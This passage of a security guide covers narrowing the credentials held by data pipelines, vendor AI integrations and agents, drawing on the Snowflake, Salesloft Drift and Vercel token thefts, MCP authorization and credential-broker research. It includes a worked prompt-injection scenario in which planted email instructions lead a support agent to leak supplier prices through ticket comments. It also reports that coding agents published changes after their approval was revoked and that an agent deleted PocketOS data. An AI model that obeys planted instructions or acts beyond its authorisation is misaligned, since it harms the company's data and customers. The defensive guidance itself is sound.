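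Narrower credentials make some repairs slower. The agent can still fix a timeout by rerunning the job, but if the shop changes its date format, the load waits until an engineer approves the new code, and the morning's sales report is a day out of date. For new columns, the team could grant the load job EVOLVE SCHEMA on the staging tables, which lets it change their structure during loading without owning them.

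Some transformation tools drop and rebuild their tables every night, so they need to own them. The team can give such a tool its own schema, containing only tables the company can recompute from other data.

### Backups that no pipeline can reach

PocketOS lost its backups along with its data because one token could delete both. The retailer should keep its warehouse backups in a separate cloud account that no pipeline has a credential for. A backup job in that account reads the warehouse and stores a copy each night. The job has permission to add copies but not to overwrite or delete them, and the storage service removes old copies on a fixed schedule. It is better to keep several weeks of copies, since a bad load may go unnoticed for days.

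The backup job has to read all the tables, so its warehouse login can expose a great deal of data. The job should therefore never run on a machine that also hosts an agent or holds files from outsiders.

Recovery features inside the warehouse don't replace these copies. Snowflake can restore a dropped table for a limited time, but a role that owns a table can shorten that time before dropping it.

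Another weakness of copies within Snowflake is that, according to Snowflake's *Access control considerations*, a copied schema keeps the permissions on its tables. A role that can delete rows from the original tables can therefore delete rows from the copies once someone gives it access to the new schema.

### Warehouse logins that work from anywhere

In spring 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many companies' Snowflake accounts. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* cites the security firm Mandiant's estimate that the campaign affected about 165 organisations. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* treats that figure as a maximum, so fewer may have lost data.

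Malware had collected the passwords from computers outside Snowflake's systems, in some cases as early as 2020. The thieves could still use them in 2024 because the customers had not changed them. The affected accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, and did not restrict logins to specific network addresses.

Changing the password would have made the stolen copy useless, and allowing logins only from approved IP addresses would have blocked the thieves' computers. A narrower role would have limited what they could copy, though it would not have prevented the login.

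MFA doesn't suit pipelines, because they run with nobody there to approve a login. Snowflake has therefore set different rules for people and programs. It first said it would block password-only logins by November 2025, but later moved the deadline. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives the revised schedule. Starting between May and July 2026, depending on the customer, new accounts for programs could no longer use passwords. Existing ones were to lose them between August and October.

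Teams should check their own accounts rather than assume the change has reached them. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub* explains that administrators can extend their enforcement dates, and it lists accounts that still rely on passwords. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which companies use to share data with outsiders.

Keboola, which sells a data pipeline platform, scheduled the change for September on the Snowflake accounts it runs. In *Action Required* (2026), it warned customers that a production job might depend on an old password even if no person had ever logged in with it, so a team might overlook that pipeline.

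Keboola moved its customers to key pairs, which let a job authenticate with a private key without sending it. Nobody can guess such a key, but it is still a static credential. Malware that copies passwords from a laptop can also copy a key file, so the address rule matters just as much after the change.

The retailer can allow its pipeline accounts to log in only from the fixed address that its loading workers use. This stops a thief on another network but not an agent behind the same address, so the repair agent should have a different address.

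As with build jobs, federation removes the stored key, here by tying a Snowflake account to the job's cloud identity. In an example for Amazon's Kubernetes service in Snowflake's *Workload identity federation*, a pod receives a two-hour token addressed only to Snowflake. The pod can then log in to the warehouse without the default cluster token or the metadata service. The data platform Databricks also accepts federated identities.

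The same Snowflake guide recommends having many jobs share a few accounts, because separate ones are hard to manage at scale. This conflicts with giving each pipeline its own account. Sharing is reasonable for jobs that need identical permissions and don't handle content from outsiders. When jobs need different permissions, the shared account ends up with every permission any of them needs, as `loader` did. The retailer has only a handful of jobs, so it can easily manage separate accounts.

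### How access grows back

Narrow permissions can widen again without causing an error, because nothing fails when a job has too much access.

Inherited roles are one cause. Suppose an engineer grants a finance role to the load job's role to fix a report. The job can now read 20 more tables, but a list of its permissions gains only one line, naming the finance role but not its tables. According to Snowflake's *SHOW GRANTS* documentation, the command lists only explicitly granted permissions, so the team has to look up each role in turn. The list of an account's roles also leaves out PUBLIC, which every account has automatically.

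Choosing a narrow default role doesn't help if the account also holds a broad one. A Snowflake session can use several roles at once, and it can read or delete data if any of those roles permits the action.

A job's role can regain ownership when the job creates a table, and it can then drop that table. In Snowflake's *managed access* schemas, table owners cannot grant access to others, but they can still drop their tables. The team should therefore create tables in advance and not let the load job create any.

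Permissions can also cover tables that don't exist yet, which Snowflake calls *future grants*. A future grant can even include ownership. The team has to revoke future grants separately from permissions on existing tables. If it revokes only a role's access to existing tables, the role still gains access to the next table anyone creates.

Shared accounts come back when someone in a hurry gives a new pipeline job an existing login. Third-party reporting tools may use the same login.

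Scheduler administrators can reach credentials in ways the permission settings don't make obvious. In Airflow 2, people who configured connections could read the passwords directly. Airflow 3 hides connection values on screen, but anyone who can edit connections may be able to run code on the workers that use them. The people who install and configure Airflow can get every credential it holds. A federated login reduces this exposure because the connection contains no secret to read, but someone who can run code on the worker can still log in as the job.

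| What widens access | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited roles | Run `SHOW GRANTS TO USER` for the account, then `SHOW GRANTS TO ROLE` for each role it lists, for every role those contain, and for `PUBLIC` | A role or table the job doesn't use |
| Ownership | Search the same results for `OWNERSHIP` | Any table the job shouldn't be able to drop |
| Future grants | Run `SHOW FUTURE GRANTS TO ROLE` for each of those roles | Any permission the job won't need on new tables |
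| Shared account | Read the account's entries in Snowflake's login history | Logins from more than one job's address or software |
| Scheduler access | List everyone who can administer Airflow, edit its connections or change workflow files, and have a test task request another pipeline's connection | An unexpected name, or a request that succeeds |

The team should also check these results for `MANAGE GRANTS`, which no pipeline should have. A role with this privilege can give itself further permissions on any table, which makes the account an issuing credential.

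The Airflow test will succeed in a standard installation because any task can read any connection. The retailer can run the review pipeline and the orders job in separate installations, so that a hijacked task in one can't request the other's logins. But maintaining two schedulers is a lot of work for a small team. Moving the most powerful logins to federation first would reduce what the shared scheduler can expose.

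## Narrowing the access held by third-party agent integrations

The retailer can choose which credentials its own build jobs and pipelines hold, but the support assistant's vendor keeps the mailbox token on the vendor's servers. The retailer should therefore assume that someone may steal the token and limit what it permits and, if the service allows it, where it can be used.

### How a vendor gets and keeps access

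The assistant got its access when an employee clicked a button to connect the mailbox. This created an OAuth *grant*, a recorded approval for an outside program to use an account, in five steps:

1. The vendor's site sends the employee's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The employee logs in to the mail provider and sees a consent screen listing those scopes. The vendor never learns the password.
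3. If the employee approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the vendor's site with a one-time code.
4. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token. It also proves that it made the original request, so a stranger who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The vendor stores both tokens. It sends the access token with each request for mail, and uses the refresh token to get a new one when that expires.

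Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out much the same sequence for MCP, the standard that connects AI agents to outside tools.

The employee is involved only until the code is issued. After that, the vendor can renew its access with nobody logged in. A refresh token often works until someone revokes it, so an inventory should list it as a static credential.

Some safeguards make a stolen refresh token harder to use. A vendor's server normally has to present its own secret along with the token, but an intruder on that server may find both. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that apps that can't store a secret securely, such as phone apps, must use refresh tokens that are either tied to the client or replaced after every use. If tokens are replaced, a thief and the real app will eventually present the same one, and the second use alerts the authorization server to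 the theft.

A vendor's software works while its customers are away, so its servers need access to every customer's tokens. An attacker who breaks into those servers may be able to steal all the tokens at once. The customers' passwords and multi-factor authentication don't stop an attacker from using stolen tokens, because each customer had already logged in when the vendor received them.

### The tokens stolen from Salesloft

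In August 2025, thieves used stolen credentials in an attack involving Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to companies for their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). No account suggests that Drift's agent misbehaved.

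According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and used it to copy code and search for secrets. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained why the tokens were stored there, although a vendor has to keep them somewhere its software can reach.

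Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders used the tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 to 18 August, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens. Google concluded that the intruders mainly wanted to collect credentials.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, reported that on 17 August the intruders copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had shared while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

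Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. This integration probably needed to create records and look up a few existing ones. If the integration's Salesforce account had been unable to read old support cases, the intruders could not have exported them with its token.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 23 August, six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that the theft had affected it.

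The intruders also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta, which sells login and identity software. The token was valid, but Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and the intruders were connecting from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this control with stopping them.

A similar theft followed that autumn at Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing. Both vendors had made their network addresses available before the attacks, so other customers could have set the same limit.

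### One employee's approval at Vercel

A vendor can expose a company that has never hired it. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes a product that let consumers use AI agents to act in their other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions.

In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment and shut the environment down. Trend Micro traces the break-in to password-stealing malware in about February. Context.ai learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the environment would not have cancelled any tokens the intruder had already copied.

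According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read its value back, but the variables the attacker read weren't marked this way. Vercel and its partners found no tampering with the packages Vercel publishes, and Vercel closed the incident in October.

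Neither company explains how a token for an application led to control of the whole account. Access to email can be enough, because many services send password-reset links and login codes there.

Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but requiring an administrator to approve new apps is a sound remedy whether or not its claim is right. With that requirement in place, the employee's attempt to authorize the app would have produced a request for review instead of a working token.

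### Keys pasted into connectors and MCP servers

Many integrations don't use OAuth at all. On 30 June 2025, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *Threat Research*, published Okta's study of plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. They examined the third-party plugin descriptions available on GitHub, which state how each plugin logs in to another company's security product:

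| Login method | Share of plugins | What the customer gives Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 75% | A key, often long-lived |
| Basic authentication | 20% | A username and password |
| OAuth 2 | 5% | An ID and secret that Copilot exchanges for short-lived tokens |

The study doesn't give the number of plugins, covers only security products on one platform, and is almost a year and a half old, so its percentages shouldn't be generalized to all agent integrations. Winterford and colleagues partly blame the security products, because a plugin can use only the login methods that the product offers.

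An API key has some advantages over a password, since an administrator can often limit its access, give it an expiry date and revoke it without disabling the account that created it. But a key is usually tied to its creator's account, so if that person leaves and the company deletes their account, the key may stop working and break the integration. The retailer should therefore create its keys under a dedicated account with a named owner.

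An MCP server can run as a web service or on the user's own machine, where it typically gets its key from a settings file when the AI application starts it. Winterford and colleagues found that every user of the machine could read the default settings files for Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Developers should restrict access to the file and, where the server allows it, keep the key in the operating system's password store. If a server accepts only a key written in the file, that key should be limited to test data.

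Developers also need to delete old credentials from these files. A community-built server for Atlassian's Jira (tickets) and Confluence (documents) used a password if it found one, then a token, and OAuth only if it found neither. If a developer set up OAuth but left the old password in the file, the server would have kept using the password.

A remote MCP server can use OAuth instead of keys stored on laptops. But the remote servers that Okta assessed gave an agent access to everything its user could reach. With Atlassian's official server, an administrator couldn't let agents edit Confluence pages without also letting them change Jira tickets, and couldn't exclude particular projects.

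### Listing grants and removing unused ones

The retailer can find its grants in each service's list of approved apps, as it did for the inventory. For Google Workspace, BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* (2026) points administrators to a page where they can search for an app by its ID and revoke its access. Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's app for this purpose. API keys won't appear in these lists, so the team also has to check each service's key page and the settings files of local MCP servers.

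The last-use dates in the inventory then show which grants the team can revoke. The security company SpyCloud was a victim of the Drift thefts even though it was no longer a Salesloft customer, and Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated its token. By contrast, Secureworks had removed its Drift integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts, according to Sophos (2025).

Cancelling a subscription or deleting an account with the vendor may leave the token valid. The team should revoke the grant at the service that issued it, then try the integration to confirm that it fails.

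### Approving fewer people, resources and actions

An administrator can often approve an app for a whole organisation in one step. If the retailer approves an email assistant for all 200 employees, an attacker who breaches the vendor may be able to read all 200 mailboxes. If only the six support staff use the assistant, approving it only for them would keep the attacker out of the other 194.

The Drift thefts show the benefit of narrow access. The intruders also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the intruders couldn't read other accounts in the same organisations because the tokens covered only accounts that someone had specifically connected.

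A grant can be narrower still if the service lets users choose a single folder, project or repository. This is usually worth the extra setup, because most agents need only a small part of what their users can see.

Vercel's case is a reason not to leave these decisions entirely to employees. Administrators should choose which apps people may connect and the broadest scopes they may approve, with each grant covering only one person's access. With MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in 2026, administrators can use the company's login system to control which employees can connect to which MCP servers, based on their groups and roles. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, individual consent is tedious and leaves security teams without a consistent policy or record.

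However, the extension automatically connects employees to every server an administrator has enabled for them, including those they will never use, so the groups need to be small. Employees also no longer see a consent screen for each server, which might have made some of them hesitate. Atlassian now supports the extension, which gives administrators the central control that Okta found missing in 2025. But InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension works only if both the login system and the MCP server support it, and that it controls connections rather than individual actions. For example, an administrator can decide which employees connect to Jira, but that doesn't necessarily prevent those employees' agents from deleting tickets.

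Read and write access should have separate grants where possible. Microsoft recommends different roles or tools for each, with extra approval for actions such as deleting and exporting. A support assistant that only summarises messages should be able to read them but not send or delete any. If it later needs to write, the retailer can create a second grant for that task and remove it afterwards.

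An agent's permissions can build up under MCP's rules. If an agent with permission to read files tries to change one, the server can reply with the additional scope required. The client then requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one, so the agent keeps access it may need later. This makes sense for a user in the middle of a task, but an agent that needed write access once may keep it. The team should reset such grants to their original scopes when it reviews them.

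### Limiting where a token works

A token for one service should not work at another. The RFC 8707 standard lets a client name the intended service when it requests a token. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to do this and servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them. The token is tied to the service only if the authorization server also supports the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

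MCP servers must not pass a client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that doing so can bypass the second service's controls and make its logs misleading. The MCP server should get its own token for the second service. If it connects several agents to that service, it also needs the user's consent for each one, so that approval of one agent doesn't carry over to another.

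Network address limits protected Okta, but CyberScoop reports that setting them for API calls is often manual work that requires information from every vendor. Okta says many services don't offer them.

Another option is a sender-constrained token, which is useless to a thief who has only a copy. Under the DPoP standard (RFC 9449), the authorization server links the token to the client's public key. The client signs a short statement about each request with the matching private key, and the service checks the signature.

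These limits address different threats:

| Limit | Thief using the token from another computer | Intruder working from the vendor's servers | Vendor's agent following planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved addresses | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Client's private key | Blocked unless the thief also took the key | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| One service | Can't use the token elsewhere | Can't use the token elsewhere | Can't use the token elsewhere |
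| Narrower scope | Can do less | Can do less | Can do less |

Key binding would have helped in the Drift thefts only if the intruders could not also take the private keys. Signing hardware would keep the keys from being copied, but an intruder on the vendor's servers might still get requests signed. Narrower scopes help in every column, so the retailer should set them first, then add an address limit where the service supports it.

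### Agreeing on expiry, revocation and logs

The grant itself should have an end date, since the vendor can keep renewing its access token. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. If a service doesn't support end dates, the retailer can record one in its inventory and have the grant's owner revoke access on that day unless someone still needs it.

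The retailer also needs to know what will happen if the vendor suffers a break-in. Salesloft could invalidate its customers' OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys it managed. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, in each outside service. Before connecting an agent, the retailer should get answers to these questions:

- Which network addresses will the vendor use, and how will it announce changes?
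- Where does it store tokens, and are the keys that protect them stored separately?
- Who can revoke access, and does that cover API keys as well as OAuth tokens?
- How soon will the vendor tell customers about a suspected theft?
- When will it delete the tokens after the contract ends?
- Which logs can customers export?

A small retailer may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can use the answers to choose between vendors. For example, it can't limit access by address if the vendor can't list its addresses.

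The retailer needs the mail provider's logs as well as the vendor's, because a thief using a stolen token from another computer contacts the mail provider directly, and those requests never appear in the vendor's logs. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, what it accessed, what it did and on whose behalf. In the Drift thefts, the intruders deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but Larsen and colleagues found that this didn't affect Salesforce's logs.

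### How four modest permissions become a dangerous one

Suppose the assistant's vendor offers the retailer an upgrade. The assistant could look up answers in the shared drive, check the shop's code for known bugs and update customers' tickets. The retailer reviews the four connections separately, and each seems reasonable:

| Connection | Permission | Why it seems safe | What it adds to the others |
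|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the support mailbox | An employee approves every reply | Lets strangers put instructions in front of the agent |
| Files | Read the shared drive | The agent can't change or share anything | Provides private documents |
| Code | Read the shop's repository | The agent can't change the shop | Provides source code and any keys left in it |
| Tickets | Comment on tickets | Comments are easy to correct | Sends text to customers without approval |

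The ticketing system emails each new comment to the customer who opened the ticket. A stranger could write to support about a late parcel and include hidden instructions to find the retailer's supplier prices and post them in a comment on the ticket. If the agent complied, the ticketing system would email the prices to the stranger. The agent would have stayed within all four permissions, and the rule that an employee must approve replies wouldn't apply to a comment.

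Together, the connections can let anyone who emails support read the company's files and code, and could also reveal other customers' emails. All three could leak through comments that customers see without an employee's approval. Disconnecting the shared drive would protect one of these sources, but requiring an employee to approve comments first would put a check on all three.

The retailer should also reduce what the agent can read, in case the employee misses something. The agent could read a folder of published help articles instead of the shared drive, and a list of known bugs instead of the repository. An approved comment could still leak another customer's email, but no longer supplier prices or source code. The team also has to check whether the agent can open web links, because it can send information out by including it in a web address.

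For this reason, Microsoft recommends tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions. A small company can do much of this analysis itself by listing, for each agent, where outsiders' text comes in, what private information the agent can read and how it can send information out.

### When a service offers only coarse scopes

The main obstacle is that many services don't offer permissions narrow enough for the task. A mail provider may let an app read either the whole mailbox or nothing. PocketOS's hosting token was similarly broad.

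Services have understandable reasons for offering broad permissions. Fine-grained permissions take work to build, and a consent screen with forty choices may lead people to approve everything. Under MCP's rules, servers should request all the scopes for an operation together, because repeated prompts annoy users. Some useful limits, such as "emails about refunds", are also hard to express as scopes.

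The customer can then reduce access by other means:

| Remedy | How it limits access | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent logs in as a user who can see only selected projects or folders | Another licence, and an account someone must look after | Services with detailed user permissions |
| Restricted copy | The agent reads an extract without sensitive fields or old records | The copy goes out of date, and changes don't reach the original | Reports, searches and summaries |
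| Proxy | A program between the agent and the service holds the credential and forwards only permitted requests | The company must run and protect it, and the vendor must agree to use it | Agents that need to write, or need limits on individual actions |
| Refusal | The vendor gets no access | The company loses the feature, and employees may connect the tool anyway | Sensitive data that no other remedy protects |

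A separate account is usually the first option to try, because it needs no new software. The agent still gets a broad scope, but over an account that has access to very little. This would have addressed part of Okta's criticism of Atlassian's server, since an agent that inherits its user's access can't open projects that are closed to that user. A separate account doesn't help if the service gives every user the same access.

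A proxy can enforce rules the service doesn't offer, such as allowing an agent to add a comment but not delete one. But it also becomes a valuable target if it holds credentials for many services. For one low-risk integration, maintaining a proxy may take more work than the integration is worth.

An organization can refuse an integration and still use the rest of the product. Sophos used Drift but never connected it directly to Salesforce, and said this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. An outright ban needs a technical block on new grants as well as a written policy, because an employee can connect an unapproved tool in less than a minute.

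The retailer's mail provider can grant access only to an entire mailbox, so the team combines two of these remedies. It creates a separate mailbox for the assistant, forwards new customer messages there and deletes the copies after 30 days. Then it revokes the vendor's access to the original mailbox. Support receives about 1,000 messages a month and has kept five years of them, so a thief who stole the vendor's token would at first find about 1,000 messages instead of 60,000. The thief could also read new messages until someone revoked the token.

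The assistant can no longer look up a complaint from last year, so an employee has to search for it. In return, the forwarding rule leaves out messages sent by staff, including any that contain credentials, like the engineer's old email with the hosting token.

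## Letting an agent use a credential without seeing it

Some services don't issue credentials as narrow as the task. For example, the retailer builds an agent to refund customers whose parcels the courier has lost. The agent reads customers' emails, so a stranger can plant instructions in one. The payment provider offers only one kind of key, which never expires and can refund any order or send money to any bank account. A credential broker can hold this key, add it to the requests the retailer allows, and refuse the rest.

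### How a broker handles a request

1. The agent sends a request without the key. It may send a placeholder instead, as in Docker's sandboxes, where the agent sees only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`.
2. The broker identifies the agent and its task. It shouldn't take the agent's word for this. The prototype that Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system.
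3. The broker compares the request's destination, method, path and parameters with the rule for that task. The method is the type of request, such as GET to read or POST to submit something.
4. If everything matches, the broker attaches the key. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) replaces the placeholder only after it has authorised the request, so a refused request never contains the secret.
5. The broker forwards the request and removes any secret from the reply, since a service may repeat part of a request in an error message.
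6. The broker logs the agent, the action and the decision, but not the key.

This rule covers the refund agent:

```
task         lost-parcel refunds
credential   payment key
method       POST
host         api.payments.example
path         /v1/refunds
body         an order number and an amount up to $50
limit        one refund per order, 20 refunds a day
```

The broker allows this request:

```
POST https://api.payments.example/v1/refunds
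order: 48213     amount: 32.00
```

It refuses this one because the rule doesn't include the path:

```
POST https://api.payments.example/v1/payouts
account: 7730915     amount: 32.00
```

Both requests use the same method and go to the same host, so a broker that checked only the destination would have attached the key to the payout request too.

The agent's program has to prove its identity to the broker without a stored password, or the retailer has only replaced one secret with another. Many designs use SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program its own certificate and renews it automatically. *AI Identity* reports that the secret store Vault has accepted these certificates directly since version 1.21.

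A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can't read a request or add a credential to it. Anthropic's deployment guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a proxy outside the agent's sandbox and describes two solutions to this problem. The proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate. Or the agent can call a custom tool, such as "refund this order", that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. A custom tool is probably simpler for one or two services, while decryption covers many services without new code for each.

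An agent might also bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest: scanning the agent's settings for tools that avoid the gateway, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping every secret on the gateway so that a tool that avoids it has no secrets to use. The last remedy fails if old copies of the secrets remain on the agent's machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, project folders and settings files that any user could read.

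Jin and colleagues compared the CapSeal broker with two set-ups that gave the agent its secrets directly. Scripted attempts to extract an API key succeeded every time against those set-ups and never against CapSeal. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. The experiment doesn't show that CapSeal prevents misuse, because no out-of-scope request succeeded in the other two set-ups either.

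A proxy requires no changes to the service and works even with services that accept only an API key, so it is the natural choice for the payment provider. Other services support alternatives to a proxy.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

The OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a token that shows whose authority it is using, and can add a second token that shows who is acting. It also names the service and scope the new token should cover. If the server grants the request, it returns a new token, which can be narrower and expire sooner than the original. A broker can keep the broad token, make the exchange and pass only the narrow one to the agent.

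The agent can see the narrow token and could leak it, but the service itself enforces the token's limits, even on requests that don't go through the broker.

How narrow the new token can be depends on the service. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026), a post about a Vercel product that issues tokens on request, gives GitHub as a good example because a token there can be limited to reading one repository. The retailer's payment provider doesn't offer a similarly narrow token, so an exchange wouldn't help the refund agent.

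Token exchange is particularly useful when one agent hands part of its task to another. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that three widely used agent frameworks have no built-in way to limit the access a helper agent receives. They built a broker that issues a new token at each hand-over, limited to the subtask and tied to the program that receives it. By their reading, the token exchange standard can record who delegated to whom and supports short token lifetimes, but it only partly ensures that access narrows and doesn't tie a token to its holder or handle revocation.

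In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked helper with a shared bearer token could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could reach exactly the actions in its subtask, an average of 1.5. The broker is designed to impose this limit, so the size of the gap mostly reflects the size of the simulated environment. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound signature check should.

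In a more informative test, an attacker who could impersonate the victim program could also use its stolen token, so the broker protects tokens only as well as it identifies programs. The tests didn't include a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

### Keys that never leave the hardware

Many computers have a security chip that signs with a private key but never releases it, so malware can't copy the key, though it may still get the chip to sign requests. The chip only helps if the service accepts signatures, and the payment provider doesn't.

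*Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, proposes a way for agents to use such keys. The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a private key kept on their own device. A program separate from the agent manages a different key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a person must sign a *mandate* with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date and any actions that need fresh approval.

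Suppose the agent has to publish a package. The software that launched the agent reads the registry's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose it. An agent sent to an imitation site has no key that works there. The key-holding program checks the action against the mandate. If publishing needs approval, the person sees a summary of the action on their phone, and their approval covers only that action. The program then signs, and the registry checks the signatures before returning a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

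The paper presents a design without a full implementation or measurements, and its security analysis is an informal argument. It concludes that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two, but this is the author's judgement based on incident reports. The paper acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature. On those systems, the design relies on a software check that an intruder with administrator access can defeat.

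### Extra rights after a person approves

The retailer sometimes owes a customer more than $50. Raising the limit would also allow larger refunds when the agent follows planted instructions, so the broker can hold a request over $50 until an employee approves it, and then allow only that refund.

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes three levels of approval. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, sends moderate-risk ones to a person, who can answer later, and holds destructive or administrative ones until someone approves them with multi-factor authentication. Access granted for low-risk requests also expires quickly. In Hartman's example, an agent receives a token that can read cloud metrics for 60 seconds and doesn't yet hold a credential for the database it will query next.

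An approval protects the retailer only if it matches what the agent then does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments, so the user approved less than the product ran. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

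Santos-Grueiro also tested what happens when an approval is withdrawn without the agent's knowledge. Coding agents read that they could publish to production, and Santos-Grueiro then revoked this permission. With one OpenAI model and two Anthropic models, a publishing service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 changes whose approval had been revoked. A service that also checked the approval at the moment of publication accepted none. After those refusals, the agents published to staging in 11 cases, which they had separate permission to do, and stopped in the other.

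Notifying the agent is less reliable. In another set of tasks, notices cut the OpenAI model's unauthorised changes from 25 in 36 runs to one, but Google's Gemma still made ten. The retailer's broker should therefore enforce approvals itself. It should tie each approval to a single order number and amount, allow it to be used only once, and check that it is still valid just before forwarding the request.

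### An evaluation of one vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether an agent can find a hidden credential in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a *connector*, such as GitHub, and the platform adds that connector's credential to requests sent to its configured address.

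On 27 September, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside the platform's sandbox, one with a connector for the economic data service FRED and one with a GitHub connector. They defined each probe's expected result beforehand. Code in the sandbox looked for credentials in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in its own outgoing requests. It called three services that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the platform had attached a credential to a request going to the wrong destination. It also called unrelated APIs and tried to reach two cloud metadata services.

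All 16 security probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result. One confirmed that the GitHub connector could still make an authenticated request, which matters because a sandbox with no network access would have passed many of the others.

The FRED connector didn't work because FRED requires its key in the URL and the vault was configured to send it in a header. No credential leaked. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from its security, so this failure counted as neither a security pass nor a security failure. A broker can hide a key and still send it in the wrong form, so someone has to maintain that configuration for every service.

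The study also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score multiplies likelihood by impact, both on a scale from one to five:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
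| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |

Kenney and colleagues write that three threats stayed at or near the high-priority threshold, but they discuss only excessive permissions and prompt injection. The third is unclear because two threats tie at 8. The scores are products of ordinal ratings based on expert judgement, which makes them weak measures, so the reasons for them are more useful than the numbers. If a token permits deletion, an agent can still use it to delete data when the token is kept in a vault. Prompt injection can change which actions the agent chooses, and the vault doesn't control that choice.

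The experiments support the low scores for finding a credential or sending it elsewhere, but they were small. The researchers didn't test redirects, a compromised destination, or planted instructions on a live agent, and they consider the last of these the most valuable next step.

### Does hiding the secret make the agent safe?

A hidden credential can't be copied and reused later. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that an attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only substitute tokens, which work only through the trusted proxy. Such a proxy would have helped at Hugging Face, where a worker's environment variables leaked before the agents could run any code on it, because the leak would have exposed only substitute tokens. Once the agents could run commands on the workers, though, they could have sent requests through the proxy themselves.

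PocketOS is a harder test because its agent needed only to make one API call, not to copy the hosting token anywhere. A broker that attached the token to every request to the hosting provider would also have attached it to the deletion request. A rule that allowed only requests for managing web domains would have blocked the deletion.

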